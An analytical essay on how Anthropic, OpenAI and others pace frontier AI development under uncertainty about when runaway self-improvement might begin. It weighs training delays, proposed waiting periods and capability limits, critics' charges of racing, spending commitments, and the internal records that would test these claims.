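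Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for companies that are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It would be expensive because Anthropic depends on recent models for most of its revenue.

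It is less clear how much research Anthropic gave up. Its staff could use the six weeks and the same chips for small experiments or for later stages of training on existing models, which would recover some of the lost time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's price change doesn't isolate investors' reaction to the delay from their reaction to the rest of the essay, but it gives no sign that they thought Anthropic was giving up the race.

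### Driving in fog

The mathematician Olle Häggström has criticised these plans with an analogy that fits an unknown threshold well, in which a driver in thick fog knows that the Grand Canyon is nearby but not where the edge is. He compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when the only safe response is to stop. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) raised the slower speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

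Whether slowing down helps depends on what a developer can do with the extra time. In *Racing to Ruin*, a slower firm reaches the same disaster later. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, slowing down gives safety research time to catch up, and the firm may avoid disaster altogether. Amodei has the second case in mind, arguing in the September essay that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

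Anthropic's own measures are small by that standard. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point at which nobody can stop it. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days. With the six-week delay, that is about four months, a third of the shorter period Amodei hoped for. The proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months over six generations, which would roughly meet Amodei's standard.

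Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Both accept that nobody knows how near runaway self-improvement is. They disagree about whether competitors would continue even if Anthropic stopped, and whether careful development makes runaway self-improvement less dangerous.

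### An agreed stopping point

OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day as Amodei, in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

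Pachocki had suggested defining the steps by a model's perplexity after its first stage of training. The better a model predicts the next fragment of a text, the lower its perplexity. Companies would agree not to go below a certain value until their methods for monitoring AI reached a specified milestone. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when the company's models began to solve open mathematical problems.

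A limit of this kind would give companies a known threshold, whereas nobody knows where runaway self-improvement would begin. Knowing the threshold helped the groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, but they held back because crossing it would bring disaster. Crossing an agreed limit would bring disaster only if the limit happened to match the real threshold, so companies would need some other reason to respect it, such as a penalty.

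The companies would also need to agree on where each of them stood. Each company measures the score on its own private code, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected that these scales cannot be compared. Kaplan also showed that the score does not capture progress made later in training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same score, about 0.904, but Anthropic's internal index of capability puts them at 127 and 142.5. A limit on only the first stage of training could push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring answers. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning may be more dangerous.

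### The charge that Anthropic is racing

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accused the company of publicly warning about self-improvement while pursuing it as fast as possible. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, publicised a statement by a group including Nobel laureates, the psychologist Steven Pinker and co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face.

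The institute's evidence goes back to 2023, when a leaked investor presentation promised an "algorithm for AI self-teaching". By 2026 Anthropic was openly delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and its filing for the share sale disclosed that Claude wrote over 90% of its own code. The institute also cites METR's finding of a nearly twofold speed-up, and Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop promises to pause unsafe development and remove some self-improvement conditions from its safety policy.

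This is good evidence that Anthropic has been deliberately automating its research for years, but weaker evidence of its motive. Any AI company would use a good programming model to write its code, since that saves money whether or not a rival is close. The weakened promises are better evidence about the race, because they reduced caution when competition was fierce. Kaplan argued that stopping alone would not help anyone, and that reason depends on rivals. However, nothing in the record suggests that uncertainty about the threshold changed the company's mind.

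Twelve days later, Amodei addressed the same tension in his second essay. He wrote that Anthropic's strategy is to show that responsible practices are possible and to spread them through competition for employees and customers, which works better for a company in the lead. He conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and that Anthropic had made mistakes, but wrote that it had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. This defends racing carefully while accepting part of the criticism. The defence could be tested if Anthropic published what it gave up each time and how much of its lead it lost.

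### Words beside contracts

Spending gives a different impression from the essays. The table compares what the two companies have asked for, done alone and planned to spend.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Asked all leading developers to accept | A wait of 60 to 90 days before new models help build their successors | Shared limits on capability |
| Did alone | Adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training by at least six weeks | Paused in August, then for 11 days in September |
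| Spending | $895.4 billion in commitments at the end of September | About $40 billion more in expected cash burn in 2027 |

Anthropic's commitments are about 13 times its yearly revenue at the third quarter's rate. A company that expected to slow down for long would not want to owe that much. But the figure dates from 18 days after Amodei's first essay, and the company must have signed many of the contracts well before then, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic changed its plans when it changed its message. Contracts signed or cancelled since September would be much better evidence. The agreement with SpaceX would be one of the easiest to cancel.

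Spending commitments buy computing capacity, which a company can use to serve customers or test models as well as to make models more capable. A company that has ordered chips can still pace its development by using more of them for customers and testing. But large fixed payments make pacing harder to sustain, because the company needs better products to sell.

The most direct evidence that uncertainty about timing holds back spending comes from Amodei. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an early 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host asked whether Anthropic was buying too little computing power for a company that expected such powerful AI so soon. Amodei answered that a company has to order capacity long before it knows its revenue, and could go bankrupt if it bought enough for the fastest growth and that growth came only a year late. Lyall's *The AI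 reckoning* reports that Amodei had earlier accused some competitors of "yoloing" towards bankruptcy.

This restraint follows the logic of waiting in Weeds's model, with bankruptcy as the risk of moving too soon. But the uncertainty was about when customers would pay, and a company could be confident that runaway self-improvement was near and still worry about paying its suppliers. The caution also faded once the money arrived, and by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was buying extra capacity at short notice.

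A long slowdown by the leading AI developers could also hurt investors, suppliers and the wider economy, since spending on AI infrastructure may reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027, according to a projection that Martin cites. Investors and suppliers therefore have reasons to keep the spending going that do not depend on how near anyone thinks runaway self-improvement is.

### Records that only developers hold

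A proper test would start with forecasts that developers recorded before the news arrived. Each company could ask the same senior researchers every quarter for the dates by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of runaway self-improvement. Analysts could then look for quarters in which the 10% and 90% dates moved apart but the 50% date stayed the same, and compare what the company did next with its earlier plans.

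Researchers would need monthly figures for the computing power used in training, research, safety work and customer service to make that comparison, as well as planned and actual dates for each training run and release. Internal budget papers would help to distinguish spending driven by fear of a rival from spending driven by revenue growth, particularly if they recorded why managers had rejected a slower plan. The dates on which companies signed, expanded or cancelled contracts would show whether a change of mind had affected spending.

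Judging a company's safety testing requires similar records. The number of days spent testing matters less than how often testers found a serious problem, whether managers then postponed the release, and whether they cut testing short because a rival had launched. Repeatedly cutting tests short just after rivals' launches would be strong evidence of racing, even at a company whose total spending never changed.

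With data from several companies, analysts could compare companies whose forecasts widened in a given quarter with those whose forecasts did not. Since the companies face roughly the same chip market and cost of capital, this would remove much of the confounding in the public record. The companies would still differ in revenue and in how dangerous they thought their own models were, so the researchers' quarterly forecasts should also include the chance of a catastrophe.

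The evaluators to whom Anthropic has given employee-like access could collect such records without sharing them with competitors. They would have to publish the results late or in combined form, because a company that saw its rivals' current forecasts and training schedules would learn how close the race was and might speed up.
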